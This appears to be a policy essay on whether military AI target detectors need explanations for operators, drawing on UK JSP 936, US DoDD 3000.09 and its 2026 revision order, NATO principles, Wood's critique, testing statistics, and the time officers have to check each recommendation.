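The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936. The directive covers most of the ministry's AI, from object detection in surveillance images to language models for personnel work, but not low-risk office tools. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff are expected to apply as far as possible.

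One of its five ethical principles is understanding. AI systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and the means of achieving this must be part of the design. These individuals can include designers, operators, regulators, civilians and allied forces. Each project team must identify the relevant groups and work out how much each needs to understand.

| What the team provides | Status in JSP 936 |
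|---|---|
| An analysis of what each group needs to understand | Compulsory |
| Information that lets people weigh the risks of using the model | Compulsory |
| A clear statement of the conditions the AI is designed for | Compulsory |
| Tests across those conditions, including realistic edge cases | Compulsory |
| A list of the model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses | Recommended |
| An interface that helps users understand the system's behaviour | Recommended |
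| Explanations of outputs, with measures of uncertainty | Recommended |
| An extra check by an expert when AI supports important or risky decisions | Recommended |

A team could therefore buy a closed target detector and arguably comply through documentation, training and testing alone. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision in terms a person can understand. It relies on testing to establish the overall risk, and forbids the use of AI where too much uncertainty remains. Similarly, its 2022 policy required the ministry to be able to audit "either the systems or their outputs" well enough to satisfy the people accountable for them, according to the extract in *Understanding for AI in UK Defence*, a training aid made with the ministry's research laboratory. The training aid suggests giving operators a summary of the risks when a full account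 would overwhelm them.

This is a sensible order of priorities, since test results may help an operator judge when to rely on a system more than a saliency map of uncertain faithfulness would. The weak point is the word "appropriately". *Through a Glass, Darkly*, an essay on transparency in military AI, says that commitments to have commanders understand these systems are already under strain in Ukraine and Gaza. It attributes this to the nature of the technology, the use of off-the-shelf products and a lack of clear guidelines on how much understanding is necessary.

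A team could treat a leaflet and an hour's training as enough to satisfy "appropriately". A stricter requirement might be that operators reject a stated share of wrong recommendations planted in a trial. JSP 936 already requires teams to write human-factors requirements with criteria for accepting the system, and these could include such a test.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the ministry's adoption of responsible AI practices as "at a formative stage". Seventeen organisations had each nominated a senior officer to oversee this work and submit yearly statements backed by evidence. These officers do not test or certify systems, so their statements show that an organisation has procedures but not that anyone understands a particular detector. The ministry has committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so the next review is due by November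 2026.

### American and NATO rules

The main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The department first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. All weapons already need extensive testing, and the department says the directive adds a review by senior officials before autonomous weapons are developed and deployed.

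Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, notes that the department includes explainability among the factors relevant to developing and using such systems. Reviewers can therefore take explainability into account, but its inclusion does not by itself require designers to show operators a reason for every target.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reports. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has shared little about how it applies the directive. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to learn whether reviewers have ever held back a weapon because nobody could explain its behaviour.

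The directive covers weapons, but much military AI only advises people. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers treating a whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a more limited update. Unless the definition changes, software that recommends targets could escape the senior review even if officers almost always follow its advice.

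On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or restricted human judgement over the use of force. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline of 3 September 2026.

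NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI include explainability and traceability, which broadly mean that people can understand a system and trace its results to their origins. The UK Ministry of Defence describes its own principles as closely aligned with NATO's, and reported in 2024 that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI.

A certificate could have more practical effect than a principle, because one ally's forces may use another's software. JSP 936 requires the responsible senior officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy. This could be difficult if an ally keeps its training data secret. A trusted certificate might help, depending on what the board tests.

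### What does a commander have to justify?

Military doctrine expects commanders to justify their decisions to subordinates, peers and the public. An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues for explanation on this basis, since a commander who cannot account for an AI system's conclusion may be unable to meet that standard.

An officer who uses a detector has to justify her own decision, not explain how the network reached its output. Suppose the detector reports a missile launcher, and she examines a second image and recognises the launcher herself. She has a good reason to act even if nobody can say how the detector found it. Another officer has only the detector's report, with a stated confidence of 90%. He can cite the detector's test results, but has no other evidence about this vehicle. He needs an explanation much more than she does, and a close-up he can compare with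 a reference picture would probably help him more than a heat map.

The law of war gives a further reason to show evidence. Wood cites a rule in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that an attacker must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. An officer cannot learn from a confidence figure whether there is a specific reason for doubt. If a system labels a man a fighter because he is carrying a long object, showing the officer the object might let her see that it could be a shovel.

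The same treaty requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. That review concerns the weapon's general behaviour, so test results and a global explanation would be more useful to the lawyers than its reasons for selecting individual targets.

After a mistake, investigators need to reconstruct what happened. JSP 936 assigns responsibility to people throughout a system's life, not just to its operator. Suppose a strike destroys a farm lorry that a detector had labelled a launcher. A saliency map made afterwards might show that the detector relied on a shadow, and investigators would then look at the people who chose the training data or designed the tests. Or the log might show that a commander used the detector in snow although testers had approved it only for desert. Without such evidence, the officer who approved the strike is likely to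 take most of the blame, because her decision is the easiest to identify.

Recorded explanations could also be used unfairly against her. If her screen highlighted the shadow, an investigator may ask why she ignored it, when she may have had only ten seconds to read the whole screen. A fair record would include how long she had and what other tasks she was handling.

These arguments support showing evidence about a target and keeping good records, but they do not establish that operators need a real-time explanation of the network's internal workings.

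### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, accepts that explanations help engineers build and repair AI systems, but doubts that they help troops much in combat. He points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on radar signals, and some missile-defence guns identify threats mainly by speed and heading. Troops can use such a weapon responsibly without an explanation of each shot if they can predict when it will work.

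When a weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. Wood considers providing explanations beforehand, but argues that a list of everything that might affect the weapon's decisions, including lighting, temperature and angle of approach, would be either too long to use or incomplete.

This is a good objection to explaining every possible decision in advance, but not to a short global explanation, such as a warning that the system misses vehicles in dust. Wood wants troops to know when a weapon will and won't work, so his disagreement with supporters of explanation is narrower than it first appears.

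If a person supervises the weapon, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, while a full one may take too long to read or require an engineer's training to understand. Wood uses an example from a 2019 paper by Cynthia Rudin, in which two heat maps explain an AI system's assessment of a picture of a dog. The maps look almost the same, although one shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other shows the evidence that it is a transverse flute.

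Wood also worries that explanations could make armies careless about training. If every system gives its reasons in plain language, commanders may assume that anyone with general training can supervise any of them. They may then treat explanations as a formality before deployment. He offers no measurements of this effect, but the concern is credible because trials have found that explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong advice.

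Wood would rather train people and systems together, so that an operator becomes more like the handler of a military dog. He says he can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, including a search for food that might be poisonous. A written description of each kind would not give a stranger the same skill. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general better than a handler, but be worse at predicting what a particular dog will do.

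In the Vicki experiment, people benefited from feedback but not measurably from explanations, which gives some support for learning through practice. But Wood usually finds out within moments what Buddy was sniffing, while an officer may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether a strike hit the right vehicle. Training exercises can supply that feedback only if they resemble the conditions of the operation.

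Software can also change more suddenly than a dog. An update may alter a detector's behaviour overnight, and if it introduces a fault, every updated copy will have that fault. JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. The operators may need retraining too, because the detector may no longer behave as they learned to expect.

Wood also argues that people are opaque, since they often cannot say how they know something. Commanders also send soldiers on missions without knowing exactly what they will do. Opacity alone is therefore a poor reason to ban a machine. However, a commander can question a soldier, and a court can punish him. He remains responsible for what he did even if his account is mistaken or dishonest. A detector cannot bear responsibility, so its users need enough information to make a decision they can fairly be held responsible for.

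### Can testing replace explanations?

JSP 936 and Wood both rely heavily on testing, which is a reasonable way to decide whether a system is good enough to use. But testing measures how often a system is wrong, and a user can't tell from that which of its answers are wrong.

Suppose tests show that 95 of every 100 targets a system recommends are genuine. An officer who receives 100 recommendations does not know which five to reject. If explanations lead her to reject two of the wrong ones and ten of the right ones, she will approve 88, including three wrong ones. The error rate among approved targets falls from 5% to 3.4%, but she loses ten genuine targets. That may be worthwhile if a wrong strike would kill civilians. But a better detector, with 97 genuine targets in every 100, would also leave three wrong ones without losing the ten. Developers might therefore do more good by spending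 money on the detector than on explanations.

Testing also has a statistical limit. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent test, the probability that it passes *n* tests without failing is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A system that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, so 300 passes in a row are good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes in a row.

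Those figures hold only for conditions like the ones in the tests, and an enemy will try to create different ones. If all 3,000 test images show vehicles in sunshine, a detector that relies on shadows may pass every test and fail under cloud. A saliency map could reveal the problem beforehand. This is a good reason to require explanations during development and testing, where Wood agrees they are valuable, but not necessarily to show an operator the same map during an attack.

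Testing can replace explanations only if it takes place and covers the right conditions. If a revised American directive shortened testing, as Gallego fears, the Pentagon could not cite thorough testing as a reason to do without explanations. Wood assumes that developers act in good faith, test their systems extensively, and will set weapons to avoid wrong targets even if this means missing some genuine ones. Rules are needed partly because some developers and commanders will not meet those standards.

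### Approval without time to check

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported on a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, where witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. As AI takes a larger part in identifying and recommending targets, people have less time to intervene. Critics are concerned about more than weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so a rule covering only autonomous weapons would not address their concern.

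Approval can lose its value when there is too little time to check each recommendation. If an officer receives 60 recommendations an hour and needs five minutes to check one properly, she can check 12. If three of the 60 are wrong and she chooses which to check at random, she will check an average of only 0.6 of the wrong ones.

An interface that cut each check to two minutes would let her examine 30 recommendations an hour, including an average of 1.5 of the wrong ones. But if her headquarters responded by sending 150 recommendations an hour, she would again be able to check only one in five. She would approve the others without checking them, whatever reasons the interface displayed.

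A rule could limit the number of recommendations to what officers can check, or treat any unchecked recommendation as rejected. Either would slow the system down, and commanders may resist that because they often want such systems for their speed. JSP 936 recommends an expert check, which would help, but the directive sets no minimum time for it.

The reason for the hurry also matters. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile may have only seconds to respond, whatever the rules require. An officer choosing buildings to bomb can often wait for a second source, unless her headquarters has set a pace that prevents it. In that case, the commanders who set the pace should share responsibility for mistakes that a proper check would have caught.

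Wood argues that explanations are not the main remedy, using the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 as his example. In 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, killing 290 civilians, after its crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. Wood attributes the mistake to failures of teamwork and communication, not to opaque software. In the account he quotes, however, the causes were overconfidence in the ship's combat system and "a poor human–machine interface". The case therefore supports better interfaces as well as Wood's emphasis on training and teamwork. A clearer display of the evidence about the aircraft might have helped the crew, even though they did not need a neural network explained to them.

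Oliverio links the witnesses' warning to earlier coverage of a deadly strike on a school in Iran in 2026. That coverage connects the strike with concerns about the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting, but that does not establish that AI recommended the school or that anyone relied on such a recommendation. To find out, investigators would need to know whether any system had proposed the building as a target, what evidence the approving officer saw and how long the officer had to examine it. They could learn who authorised the strike from a record of the approval, but they would need more than that record to tell whether anyone had checked the target.
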